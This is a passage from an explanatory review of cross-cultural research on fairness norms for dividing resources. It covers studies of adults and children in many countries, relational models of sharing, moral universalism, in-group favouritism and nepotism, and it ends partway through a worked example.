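Other Indian results conflict too. Hassan and Ahmed list several studies in which Indians preferred need, and several in which they preferred equality or gave weight to both need and merit. Some of the equal splits are hard to interpret. In Hassan and Ahmed's own Malaysian study, 78 working people on an executive MBA course read about resources that a needy employee and a meritorious one both wanted. They rated which division their workplaces would usually choose, on a scale from everything for the needy employee to everything for the meritorious one. Equality was the most common answer, and making one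 of the employees the manager's brother had little effect. But an even split is also the natural compromise between need and merit, so respondents might choose it because they give weight to both claims, without thinking that equal shares are fair in general.

The clearest evidence that collectivism doesn't determine which norm people prefer comes from a comparison of two collectivist societies. *Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice* (Murphy-Berman and Berman, 2002) asked people in Hong Kong and Indonesia to rate someone who distributed resources by merit or by need. Respondents in Hong Kong thought merit was fairer and more principled, while Indonesians thought need was fairer. Hong Kong was much richer than Indonesia, so scarcity could explain the difference.

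The Hong Kong respondents also thought that the allocator who favoured merit was less nice and more selfish. If researchers had asked them only which allocator they liked better, they might have seemed to favour need. This matters whenever researchers ask people which of two decisions they prefer, because people may like one allocator better but consider the other fairer.

Marín's finding that Indonesian participants preferred equity to equality is consistent with the later finding that Indonesian participants preferred need to merit. Someone who ranked need first, equity second and equality last would choose equity in a survey that offered only equity and equality, but need in one that offered only equity and need.

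Political history may matter as well. Hassan and Ahmed describe a study in which Cohn, White and Sanders used vignettes in Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Russia, France, Spain and the United States. The researchers expected and found more support for need in the formerly socialist countries and more for merit in the Western ones.

Recent work on India has turned to people's beliefs about those in need. *How Karma Harms and Helps Generosity Toward Those in Need* (White and Willard, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 6,049 people across India, Singapore and the United States. As its title indicates, belief in karma can reduce or increase generosity. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people give less help to the poor and the sick when they blame them for their troubles. Someone who believes in need as a norm may therefore still deny Carl a larger share if they think he brought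 his illness on himself. These studies are about generosity and do not replicate the bonus vignettes, but they suggest one reason why answers to such vignettes vary so much.

### Hierarchy and the taste for equity

Ronald Fischer and Peter Smith's 2003 meta-analysis, *Reward allocation and culture*, pooled studies that compared equity with equality. Silva and Caetano report that it covered 14 countries and found that people in more hierarchical countries preferred equity more strongly and thought better of allocators who used it. Collectivism did not significantly predict people's preferences.

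Collectivist countries tend to be hierarchical, which may have hidden an effect of collectivism. If collectivism raised the share of people who choose equality by ten points and hierarchy lowered it by ten, a country with both traits would have the same share as a country with neither. Silva and Caetano offer a similar explanation.

The meta-analysis could also have missed a modest effect, because a simple correlation across 14 countries has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. Effects of culture are usually smaller than that. *Examining the impact of Culture's consequences* (2010), which combined 598 studies, found an average correlation of 0.18 between individuals' scores on Hofstede's values and various outcomes at work. Correlations between country averages are often larger than those between individuals, but the 14-country meta-analysis still can't show that collectivism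 has no effect.

When the only options are equity and equality, people who are comfortable with unequal shares will tend to choose equity. This can explain why hierarchy is linked to equity even though hierarchical societies are not known for paying strictly by output. It also fits the sixty-country results for China and India, where the source of an inequality mattered least to spectators. People who are comfortable with unequal shares may accept that some get more than others without thinking that the extra has to be earned through work.

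People in hierarchical, collectivist societies may also count different things as contributions. Besides performance, Silva and Caetano mention length of service, social skills and *guanxi*, the Chinese term for personal connections that carry mutual obligations. They add that need may include a duty to help an employee's extended family. So a Chinese manager and an American one could both say that they reward contribution and still pay Ana, Ben and Carl quite differently, much as the Paris bank clerks and their managers disagreed about whether a Parisian upbringing counted.

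*Justice and Guanxi in Hiring* reports an experiment in which American and Chinese students judged the fairness of hiring decisions based on equity, equality, need, or guanxi (personal connections). In some conditions, the Americans rated equity fairer than the Chinese did, and the Chinese rated guanxi fairer than the Americans did. But in some conditions the Americans also rated equality and need fairer than the Chinese did, the opposite of what the common claim predicts.

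### What employers do and what employees want

Most of this evidence comes from asking students about hypothetical bonuses. In *How Do Organizations Allocate Rewards?*, Fischer, Smith and colleagues (2007) studied reports of which norms workplaces used in Germany, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, the United States and Brazil. They tried to predict these reports from features of the organisation, the national economy and national values. The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which includes mastery (getting ahead through one's own efforts) and embeddedness (keeping to one's place in the group and its traditions).

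Organisations relied more on equity in countries that scored high on mastery, and features of the organisation also affected how much they used it. They relied more on need where unemployment and embeddedness were high. Only features of the organisation predicted their use of equality. Embeddedness is the value in this scheme that comes closest to collectivism, so these results link collectivism to need rather than equality. The link with unemployment gives the scarcity explanation some support. But with so few countries, one unusual country could have produced any of the national results, and an organisation's practices don't always match what its staff think is fair.

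Adamovic surveyed 3,432 employees from 28 countries in two waves, measuring each person's cultural values instead of assigning everyone their country's score. These values were related to the fairness norms the employees preferred. This claim is more defensible than the one about whole societies because it allows for an individualist in Jakarta and a collectivist in Chicago. General values may still be an imprecise guide, however. Morris and Leung cite 1995 work by Leung, Bond and Schwartz, which found that specific beliefs predicted behaviour better than general values did.

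Adamovic also found that employees thought supervisors who rewarded performance were fair, but could think the same of supervisors who divided rewards equally or rewarded help beyond the job description. People may therefore accept norms other than the one they prefer. Studies that force them to choose one norm may exaggerate how much they would disagree in a real workplace.

### How much of the claim survives

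Chinese participants who divide a reward with a friend tend to treat the friend more generously than Americans do. When the Chinese participants have done most of the work, this often means splitting the reward equally. The evidence here does not justify extending this finding to strangers or to collectivist societies in general.

The evidence on equity supports the claim somewhat better. Meritocrats were more common in the more individualist of the sixty countries, though individualism may not be the cause. But many people in collectivist societies prefer equity to equality, and they may differ from Americans mainly in what they count as a contribution.

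India and the United States seem to differ most clearly on need, which is also the norm with the least evidence. Indians probably give need more weight than Americans when dividing a bonus, but studies within India conflict, and poverty looks at least as likely a cause as collectivism. Nobody appears to have repeated the bonus vignette with representative samples as large as those Almås and colleagues used to study luck and merit.

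## How do people acquire the fairness norms of their society?

Comparisons between adults have not settled what produces a society's fairness norm, but studies of children can show when differences between societies appear. In every society researchers have tested, children come to object to getting less than another child. Societies differ more in whether children will turn down an unfair advantage and in how closely children match rewards to work.

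### Twelve sweets in Germany, Namibia and Kenya

Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015), in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, had 155 children aged 4 to 11 play a fishing game in pairs. Some lived in a German suburb. Others were Haiǁom, a people in Namibia who live partly by gathering food and discourage anyone from accumulating wealth. The rest were Samburu, Kenyan herders whose elders hold most of the wealth and make most of the decisions. The children used magnetic rods to fish cubes out of two tanks. Unknown to them, some cubes were less magnetic and fell off, so in the main condition one child always caught 9 cubes and the other 3. The experimenter then put 12 sweets between the pair, one for each cube, and left the children alone to divide them.

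| | Germany | Haiǁom | Samburu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 56 | 45 | 54 |
| Pairs that split equally when each child caught 6 | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Pairs that split equally when they caught 9 and 3 | 9 of 27 | 4 of 22 | 1 of 26 |
| Pairs in which the child who caught 9 got more sweets | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Median number of sweets for the child who caught 9 | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |

In the formula from the previous section, k is the weight on equity. A child who caught 9 of the 12 cubes should get 9 sweets if k is 1 and 6 if k is 0. The medians correspond to a k of 1 in Germany and one third among the Haiǁom. For the Samburu, k is slightly below 0, so the child who caught more did not get a bigger share.

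The German pairs fell mainly into two groups, which the median doesn't show. About half matched the sweets exactly to the catch, and a third divided them equally. The Haiǁom pairs were less likely than the Germans to split the sweets exactly equally, but their unequal splits were closer to equal.

In another condition, the experimenter did the fishing and handed 9 cubes to one child and 3 to the other. The most common division in all three societies was 6 sweets each, so the children were not simply copying the numbers of cubes.

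The Samburu result is harder to interpret. The children kept the sweets, and in some Samburu pairs one child took all 12. Most Samburu pairs also divided the sweets unequally when both children had caught 6, although an equal split would have satisfied both equity and equality. Their divisions may therefore reflect who got hold of the sweets more than what either child thought was fair. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that Samburu children have little practice in dividing things because their elders do it, and that people in small communities have less reason to make each exchange proportional because they can even things out over many exchanges. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers tested only one community in each society, and the three communities also differ in wealth and schooling.

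### What changes between the ages of four and eleven

In all three societies, older children divided the sweets more equally than younger children did after equal catches, and less equally after unequal ones. Schäfer and colleagues did not find that the differences between the societies grew with age, but with about 25 pairs per society in each condition, they could easily have missed such a change.

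A much larger study removed self-interest from the choice. Huppert, Cowell and colleagues (2019), in *The development of children's preferences for equality and equity*, analysed the choices of 2,163 children aged 4 to 11 in cities in 13 countries. In each of three cases, the child divided four candies between two imaginary children and could not keep any. In one, the first recipient had hardly any candies and the second had lots. In another, the first had done all their work and the second had played all day. In the third, the first had a leg in a cast and the second was unhurt. The paper uses "equity" for any extra share given to the poor, hardworking or injured child. In the terms used here, only the case about work tests equity, and the other two come closer to testing need.

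Four- and five-year-olds mostly gave nearly equal shares. Older children gave more to the poor child and to the hardworking one. Their preference for the injured child also grew, but levelled off at about age 8. Children favoured the poor child most strongly, then the hardworking child, then the injured one. They may have favoured the poor child over the injured one because candy can make up for a lack of candy but cannot heal a broken leg, rather than because they think poverty matters more than injury. Children who wanted both recipients to end up with the same amount would also give more to the poor one, so this case does not fully separate need from equality.

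Culture mattered less than age. Huppert and colleagues measured culture with Hofstede's individualism scores, which ranged in their sample from 12 for Cuba to 91 for the United States. They estimated that moving from the Cuban score to the American one would shift about 0.3 of a candy from the lazy child to the hardworking one, while growing from age 4 to 11 would shift about 0.7. Children in more individualistic countries also gave slightly more to the poor child, the opposite of what we would expect if collectivism made people favour need. When the researchers analysed the injured child separately, individualism made no detectable difference.

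Huppert and colleagues also conclude that children in individualistic countries move away from equal shares at a younger age. The evidence is thin, because the combined analysis only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) and none of the three cases was significant on its own.

Children in the collectivist countries studied also gave more to poor and hardworking recipients as they got older. Later summaries have overstated the cultural contrast. For example, Goudarzi, Badaan and Knowles (2022) write in *Neoliberalism and the Ideological Construction of Equity Beliefs* that children from collectivist cultures preferred equal distributions regardless of merit or need.

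### Getting less and getting more

A child who complains about a smaller share may care about fairness, or may just want more. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) separated dislike of getting less from dislike of getting more. They tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In each pair, one child, aged 4 to 15, decided whether to accept an experimenter's division of treats. If that child refused, neither got anything. Some of the deciding children faced offers of 1 treat for themselves and 4 for their partner, and others faced the reverse. The researchers compared how often children refused these offers with how often they refused 1 treat each.

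Blake and colleagues found that children in all seven societies gave up their single treat to stop another child from getting 4. Children did this by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in the Maya village in Mexico. In the United States, Canada and Uganda, children also came to refuse 4 treats when their partner would get only 1, but this developed several years later. Blake and colleagues did not find it in the other four countries.

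Refusing to get less than a partner is weak evidence of a fairness norm, because it deprives the partner of 4 treats and may come from spite or rivalry. Refusing to get more is better evidence, although a child may do it to look fair in front of others. It is less certain that this second kind of refusal is absent in four countries than that it is present in three, because only 437 children faced the favourable offers, about 62 per country across a wide range of ages, and some societies may teach people to refuse an advantage only in adolescence or later.

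Children who accept an advantage for themselves may still object when somebody else takes one. *Children across societies punish unfairness* reports a later experiment with more than 500 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Each child learned how another child had divided six candies with a peer, and could cancel the division so that neither got any. In every country, children cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones, even when they had to give up one of their own candies to do so. This includes India and Peru, where Blake and colleagues had not found children refusing a larger share. Children in these two countries may have known the norm of equal shares all along and differed from American children in how much they would give up to follow it. In the model from the first section, they would then differ in β, the weight on fairness,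 and not in m, the share a person thinks fair.

### Games in small-scale societies

The best-known evidence that adult sharing varies across societies comes from games that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in fifteen small-scale societies, and from follow-up studies. In a dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. In an ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Blake and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people in societies with more market exchange gave and offered more equal shares.

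These games measure how much people will give up for someone else, or how much they think they must offer to avoid a refusal. They can't show whether people prefer equity to equality. Neither player has done any work for the money, so neither has contributed more than the other, and each player's contribution cᵢ counts as one half. The formula then gives

sᵢ = k/2 + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2

whatever k is. Goudarzi and colleagues make the same point about most games of this kind. Players usually learn nothing about each other's needs either.

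Blake and colleagues suggest that growing up among people who trade with strangers may also teach children to refuse an advantage. Their results only partly support this. Children in Ugandan farming villages came to refuse the larger share, but the researchers did not find this among children in Dakar, a city of 3 million where many people work in trade and services. They note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain the Ugandan result but could equally be a coincidence.

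### What adults in Shanghai and Norway think children should learn

Children also learn from how adults treat them. Cappelen, Falch and colleagues studied this in Shanghai and Norway in *Acceptance of inequality between children* (2022; final version in *The Economic Journal*, 2025). Two children did the same task, but only one earned money for it. An adult then decided whether to move some of the money to the other child. The researchers varied the children's age (5, 9, 13 or 17) and whether luck or performance had decided who earned the money.

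According to Urban's account of the study, which had over 6,000 adult participants, 62% of the Norwegians equalised the children's earnings completely, compared with 19% of the adults in Shanghai. On average, adults in Shanghai left twice as much inequality. Income, education and parenthood did not explain the gap. In both places, adults accepted more inequality between older children than between younger ones. They also accepted more when it came from performance, though the cause mattered more to the Norwegians.

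The researchers also asked whether it is important for children to learn that life is not always fair. Most adults in both places agreed, but those in Shanghai agreed more strongly. People who agreed more strongly also left more inequality in place, perhaps because they saw the unequal reward as a lesson. But the researchers didn't randomly vary this belief, so they can't show that it caused the choices. They also asked about it after the adults had chosen, and an adult who has just left a child with nothing has a reason to say the experience is good for children.

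Schools in Shanghai and Norway differ in the same direction. Urban notes that children in Shanghai encounter academic rankings and elite sports programmes early, while Norwegian schools give no grades until the eighth year. Tungodden told Science Norway that people's views "start on day one". The experiment doesn't show that, because the adults made the decisions, but it does show that children in the two places probably grow up with different examples of what adults will accept.

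### Evidence on causes

Adults' examples can change how much children share, at least briefly. In *The Development of Social Comparisons and Sharing Behavior Across 12 Countries*, Samek, Cowell and colleagues describe earlier work with children aged 3 to 8 in India and the United States. Children in both countries shared less after they saw a parent make a stingy donation, but only the Indian children shared more after they saw a generous one. The children changed how much they gave, but they may have kept the same idea of a fair share.

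A randomised trial in the United States gives stronger evidence about fairness norms themselves. In *The Effect of Early Education on Social Preferences*, Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020) studied children whom researchers had randomly assigned at age 3 or 4 to preschool, to a programme for their parents, or to neither. At age 7 or 8, the children who had attended preschool held more egalitarian fairness views. The parenting programme led children to put more weight on efficiency (the total amount to be shared) relative to fairness. Because assignment was random, these effects are causal.

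Children usually move away from equal shares as they get older, but preschool moved them toward equal shares, so it did not simply speed up their development. The trial shows that early education can change a child's norm, but not how much of the difference between, say, Norway and China comes from education.

The other randomised programme gave scholarships to girls in Kenya who did well in exams at the end of sixth grade. The scholarships covered school fees and included a grant for supplies over the next two years, and the programme raised exam scores (Kremer, Miguel and Thornton, *Incentives to Learn*). Jakiela, Miguel and te Velde (2015), in *You've earned it*, later combined data from this trial with an experiment in which young women divided money. Higher academic achievement made the women less willing to take what another person had earned by working, and moved their choices toward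 an even split in a modified dictator game.

This result is also causal, but attributing it to achievement requires assuming that the scholarships affected the women's choices only by improving their learning. A programme that pays girls for high marks may also teach them directly that people should keep what they earn. The women also did not simply move toward equity, since respect for earnings and a preference for even splits can conflict.

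*How Fair Shares Compare* (Jakiela, 2014) found a related pattern in villages in western Kenya. Villagers generally did not give more to people who had produced more through their own effort, but those who were more educated or lived closer to the road did. This is only a correlation, and these villagers may differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

Goudarzi and colleagues looked for the influence of whole economies, using data from more than 160 countries between 1995 and 2019. They measured how neoliberal each country's institutions were, meaning, roughly, how low its taxes and social transfers were and how lightly it regulated work. They compared this with answers to a survey question that ran from 1, "Incomes should be made more equal", to 10, a call for larger income differences as incentives for effort. In simplified form, their model is

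Eₜ − Ē = a(Eₜ₋₁ − Ē) + b(Nₜ₋₁ − N̄) + other terms

Here E is a country's average answer and N is its score for neoliberal institutions. Ē and N̄ are the country's long-run averages of E and N, and t is the survey wave, with waves about four years apart. The model therefore compares each country with itself at other times.

When a country's institutions were one point more neoliberal than usual, its people's answers in the next wave were about a quarter of a point closer to the incentives end of the scale (b = 0.24, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.40). The researchers found no clear effect in the other direction, though they note that four years may be too short for beliefs to change institutions.

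They conclude that neoliberalism helped shift people from equality toward merit. The order of events makes this more believable than a simple correlation would, but nobody assigned institutions at random. A recession or a new government could change both policy and opinion, and the model adjusts only for income inequality and human development. The survey question is also a poor measure of equity, because someone who thinks equal incomes would be fairest might still choose a 9 if they believe people work harder when pay differs.

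It is easy to find an institution that fits a result, and China is an example. Tungodden speculates that living under a communist system made people there more accepting of inequality. Goudarzi and colleagues describe the market reforms after Mao's death as China's version of neoliberalism. Either or both could explain why Chinese spectators left so much inequality in place.

### Can learned norms change?

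People may keep a learned norm for life. In the American trial, the effect of preschool lasted several years, and the Kenyan scholarships, even after they ended, still had some effect on young women's choices. But no study described here followed the same people from childhood through adulthood in several countries, so it is unclear how long such effects last or how easily later experience reverses them.

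The estimates by Goudarzi and colleagues suggest that national opinion can have a stable part and a changeable one. Their estimate of a was about −0.03, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.26, so answers unusually favourable to income differences in one wave did not help predict whether a country's answers would be unusual in the next. But the model includes a long-run average for each country, so this result does not mean that lasting differences between countries disappear. A developer that collects judgments about fair pay in one year could therefore record a temporary swing in opinion along with a norm that has lasted for decades.

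Learning a norm from one's society doesn't make it arbitrary, and whether its origin affects its validity is a separate question. Comparing migrants with the people they left behind would be more informative about how stable norms are. Samek and colleagues mention a study in Australia that found similar prosocial behaviour among preschoolers from Turkish migrant families and other Australian preschoolers. The Turkish children may have picked up local habits, or the two groups may have behaved alike anyway.

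## How do relationships and group membership change what people think fair?

People grow up with different fairness norms for different relationships. An adult may look after a sick parent without expecting anything back, take turns buying milk with a housemate, and want to be paid by the hour at work.

A relationship can change which norm people apply. For example, Ana, Ben and Carl might divide their 900 by work if they are colleagues and by need if they are siblings. Group membership can change whose claims count, and for how much. Someone may sincerely believe in equal shares but have only their compatriots in mind. Two people who hold the same norm can therefore disagree about a division because they disagree about who is entitled to a share.

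### Communal and exchange relationships

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills proposed the simplest account of the first effect in 1979. They held that it is appropriate to give a benefit in return for a benefit in an exchange relationship, and because the other person needs it in a communal one. Clark discusses the research in a Faculti interview, *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (2023). When someone returned a benefit, people who wanted an exchange relationship liked that person more, while people who wanted a communal relationship liked them less.

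Suppose Ana drives Carl to the hospital and he sends her money for petrol. If they are colleagues, she may be pleased. If they are close friends, she may be a little hurt, because he has treated her help as a paid service.

The distinction predicts that friends and relatives will share according to need, and business partners according to something close to equity. But Mills and Clark add that people in communal relationships, including close romantic ones, also give benefits just to show concern. And a rule that benefits should be repaid doesn't determine how two people should divide something they produced together.

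### Fiske's four models

The anthropologist Alan Page Fiske proposed that people organise most of their social life by combining four models. He explored the idea among the Moose people of Burkina Faso, then concluded that it applied much more widely, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*. Rai and Fiske's *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (2011) later matched each model with a moral motive, so we can say what each one predicts about Ana, Ben and Carl.

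| Model | What people attend to | Norm it predicts | How the 900 might go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Who belongs to the group | Need | Carl's bill first, then an even split: 200, 200, 500 |
| Authority ranking | Who ranks above whom | Larger shares for higher ranks | Most to whoever is senior |
| Equality matching | Who is ahead and who is behind | Equality | 300 each |
| Market pricing | Ratios | Equity | 540, 270, 90 |

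Authority ranking doesn't correspond to equity, equality or need. In nearly every experiment described so far, someone who thinks the eldest should get the most would have to pick a norm they don't hold.

To support the theory, Fiske cites ethnographic fieldwork and 19 experimental studies with people from five cultures. He also says that cultures use different rules to put the models into practice, which is surely true but makes the theory hard to test on divisions of money. If two brothers split their earnings by hours worked, a defender of the theory can say that brothers who work together in their society use market pricing. To predict anything, researchers have to find out which model people associate with a relationship before they look at what people do.

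### The same people, different relationships

*How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 423 adults, representative of the United States by age, race and gender. Participants rated how far each of 20 relationships ought to serve certain functions. These included care (help that doesn't depend on repayment), reciprocity (coordination between people with similar status or claims) and hierarchy (coordination between people with unequal status or claims). A score near 100 means people strongly expected the function, and a negative score means they thought it was out of place.

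The same people expected very different things of different relationships. Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity but only 25 for care. A boss and an employee scored 85 for hierarchy, 29 for reciprocity and 8 for care. Romantic partners scored 92 for care and 85 for reciprocity, so Americans seem to want their partners both to help them unconditionally and to do their share. This fits poorly with any theory that sorts relationships into communal and exchange ones.

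Earp and colleagues then asked 1,320 other Americans to judge how wrong certain actions would be in ten of these relationships. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. So a norm for siblings isn't simply a stronger version of the norm for acquaintances.

These ratings measure what people expect of a relationship, and participants did not divide any money. "Reciprocity" also covers both equality and equity, so two housemates who split the electricity bill evenly and two who each pay for what they use could both rate it highly.

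*Focusing attention on others' negative emotions reduces the effect of social relationships* reports an experiment in which each child chose how to divide something with a friend and with a stranger. The recipient's familiarity predicted whether the child chose an equal split. According to the title, the relationship mattered less when the researchers drew attention to others' negative emotions, so some of the difference may come from how readily children think about a stranger's feelings.

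How differently people treat friends and strangers varies between societies. *Variations in limited resources allocation towards friends and strangers* compared children and adolescents from four African peoples (Hadza, Iraqw, Meru and Haya) with Russians, Tuvans and Buryats. In general, participants were selfish or divided equally with strangers, and more often put friends ahead of themselves. The African groups made more equal and more generous choices toward strangers than the Russians did, and distinguished less between strangers and friends.

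In both experiments the children kept part of what they divided, so they may have followed the same norm with everyone but been willing to give up more for a friend. The same may be true of Leung and Bond's Chinese participants and their in-group partners. Children of about five share as readily with strangers as with friends when they lose nothing by sharing, but less readily with strangers when they do. A better test of whether relationships change the norm would have impartial spectators, who keep nothing themselves, divide the same earnings between two siblings and then between two colleagues.

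### A thousand dollars for two other people

The evidence on group membership is much broader. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 63,788 people in sixty countries, nearly all by telephone, through the 2020 Gallup World Poll. Respondents were asked to imagine that they had earned 1,000 dollars (or a comparable sum in local currency) and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five versions, then divided the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

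The design isolates group membership well. Neither recipient has done any work and neither is poorer, so equity, equality and need all imply an equal split of 500 each. If a respondent gives the friend 700, none of the three norms explains the extra 200.

Cappelen and colleagues interpret the answers with a small model. Let α_G be the weight a person puts on the in-group member's welfare and α_S the weight on the stranger's. If the value of money to each recipient rises with its logarithm, the person does best by giving the in-group member the fraction

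α_G / (α_G + α_S)

People who weight the two recipients equally will give half to each, whether they care a great deal about everybody or little about anybody. The measure therefore captures moral universalism, the degree to which someone treats strangers as generously as people close to them, rather than generosity in general.

On average, respondents gave 63.4% to the closer person, which implies they weighted that person about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger. Half of all decisions were even splits, and about a quarter of respondents split evenly every time. In 15% of decisions, the closer person received everything. Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries.

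To check whether people favour their own while believing that they shouldn't, the researchers asked a random half of the respondents what they would do if they did what they thought morally right. The closer person's share fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Telling some of these respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no detectable difference. The bias toward one's own therefore seems to belong mostly to m, the division a person thinks fair (see the first section), and to have little to do with giving in to temptation. However, the questions were hypothetical, and people can easily describe their own habits as moral when an interviewer asks.

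### Variation between and within countries

People in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person about 26% of the money, while people in Ethiopia gave 46%. Richer countries tended to be slightly less universalist, though the correlation is weak (r = −0.24, p = 0.07).

This ranking is quite different from the one for luck and merit. The United States and Norway are almost next to each other here, though their people differ widely in how much inequality they leave between two strangers. Knowing whether someone thinks a lottery winner should keep the prize apparently doesn't help much in predicting how that person treats outsiders. China is near one end of both rankings, so someone who looked only at China might think the two are related.

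How people treat strangers also depends on whether the stranger is a compatriot or a foreigner. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East treated strangers from their own country relatively well compared with foreigners, while Western Europeans were especially even-handed between the two. An individual's answers to the domestic and foreign questions correlated at only 0.32, so a person who gives a neighbour no advantage over a stranger may still favour compatriots over foreigners.

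Country differences nevertheless explained only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. The true figure is probably higher, because careless answers count as individual variation and each person gave only three answers. Even so, nationality is a poor guide to how universalist someone is. Education is also a poor guide unless one knows the country, because graduates were more universalist than other people in rich Western countries and less so in poorer ones.

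In 11% of the decisions, respondents gave less to the closer person than to the stranger. Many of these answers seem to be mistakes, since the people who gave strangers the most by this measure were less likely to report having recently helped a stranger. Cappelen and colleagues judged that some respondents had mixed up the two recipients, and reversed the answers of 6.8% of the sample. Nearly all the results hold without this correction, but the estimate of how much living under democracy makes people more universalist does not.

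Universalism also correlates with trust. The World Values Survey asks people how much they trust their family, their neighbours and people they know, and how much they trust foreigners, people of other religions and people they meet for the first time. The gap between these two kinds of trust is smaller in more universalist countries (r = −0.64 after adjusting for income, −0.41 before). People may trust strangers where strangers treat them well, or people who have learned to trust strangers may become more generous to them. A correlation between country averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

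### Compatriots and arbitrary groups

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a game. Each player received 10 units and chose how many to give to a partner, who had the same choice. Every unit given was doubled, so the pair did best if both gave everything, but each individual did best by giving nothing. Participants played twelve times, with partners from their own country, from another country, and of unknown nationality.

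Participants gave compatriots more in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It was small, about 0.3 of a unit out of 10. It was about as large when choices stayed private as when the researchers said they would publish them under a pseudonym, so concern for reputation probably doesn't explain it.

This favouritism hardly differed between countries. Its standard deviation was 1.25 within countries and 0.13 between them, so only about 1% of the variance was between countries. Romano and colleagues found no link with the rule of law, religion or the strength of kinship ties, whereas Cappelen and colleagues found less universalism where kinship ties are tight. The two studies may have measured different things. In the game, every unit given reduced the player's own payoff, though for most participants the units were hypothetical. People also expected compatriots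 to give more, and those expectations were correlated with the favouritism. Someone who gives more to a partner because they expect more back may not think that compatriots deserve more.

People can favour their own group even when it has no history. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments in which they sorted Bristol schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small rewards between two anonymous others and could not give himself anything. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys divided the rewards fairly evenly, so they clearly knew the equality norm. When the recipients came from different groups, the boys favoured their own, and sometimes accepted a smaller reward for their group to keep it further ahead of the other.

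### War and equality inside the group

If people apply equality mainly within their group, a threat to the group might make them more egalitarian only toward its members. *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (Bauer, Cassar and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 543 children in Georgia, six months after the war with Russia, and 586 adults in Sierra Leone, where a civil war had ended about a decade earlier. In the Sharing Game, adults chose either 10 tokens for each player, or 15 for themselves and 5 for their partner. In the Envy Game, they chose either 10 each, or 13 for themselves and 16 for their partner. Children had similar choices with small prizes. The partner was either from the same village or school class (the in-group), or from a distant village or another school.

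| Share choosing the equal option | Least affected by war | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing, Georgia, in-group partner | 49% | 68% |
| Sharing, Georgia, out-group partner | 51% | 32% |
| Sharing, Sierra Leone, in-group partner | 32% | 57% |
| Envy, Georgia, in-group partner | 25% | 58% |
| Envy, Sierra Leone, in-group partner | 16% | 43% |

These figures are for Georgians aged 7 to 12 and Sierra Leoneans who were between 7 and about 20 during the war. Younger Georgian children showed no effect, and Sierra Leoneans who were over 20 during the war showed a weak one.

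The Sharing Game is the better measure of fairness, because choosing the equal option means giving something up and helps the partner. In that game, the increases for in-group partners were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 in Georgia and 0.097 in Sierra Leone), though the gap between in-group and out-group widened significantly in Georgia. The Envy Game gave clearer results, but its equal option leaves both players with less, so people could choose it out of spite.

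War exposure was not random either, though in Georgia it may have been close to random, because the war lasted a week and much of the damage came from aircraft, artillery and tanks. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016), a review of the wider evidence, found that war tends to increase local cooperation. It found only "some indication" that the effect is specific to the in-group, and that caution seems right.

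### Favouring relatives

Relatives are a harder case than compatriots because many people think it wrong *not* to favour them. Philosophers call such duties special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines them as owed to some people and not to everyone, for instance to friends, family, colleagues, fellow citizens, or people one has made promises to.

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that people judge others by their obligations to family. Participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. But when helping one meant not helping the other, they thought worse of someone who helped the stranger than of someone who helped the relative. A plausible explanation is that people expect relatives to help each other, so helping a relative earns little credit and passing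 over one looks like a failure.

Suppose an uncle pays his nephew's rent out of his own salary. Most people would call this decent, and some would call it his duty. If the same uncle runs a public office and gives his nephew a job there, it is nepotism, even though he may care about his nephew just as much, because the job wasn't his to give away. When he took office, he accepted obligations to the other applicants and to the public. The Stanford list includes colleagues and promises, so it can cover these obligations too. People can therefore agree that family comes first and still condemn the appointment.

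People may well disagree about less clear-cut cases of favoring relatives. A family firm belongs to the family, but its employees could reasonably expect promotion on merit. If relatives paid for an official's education and expect support in return, refusing to help a nephew can look like a betrayal, and the official may feel that both helping and refusing are wrong.

The amount of nepotism in a country is weak evidence of what its people think is fair. Earlier research had found more nepotism in poorer countries, so Jain, Gál and Orosz (2022), in *Nepotistic Hiring and Poverty From Cultural, Social Class, and Situational Perspectives*, expected Hungarians to hire relatives more readily than Americans. In their experiment, the 176 Americans showed a stronger tendency to do so than the 191 Hungarians. The samples were small and not representative, so the result hardly shows that Americans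 are more nepotistic. But it suggests that the higher rate of nepotism in poorer countries may come from scarce jobs or weak enforcement of hiring rules as much as from a different norm.

### One hundred units between two people

To see how the two effects combine, suppose two people produced 100 units together. One did 70% of the work. The other did 30% and owes 40 units for medicine.

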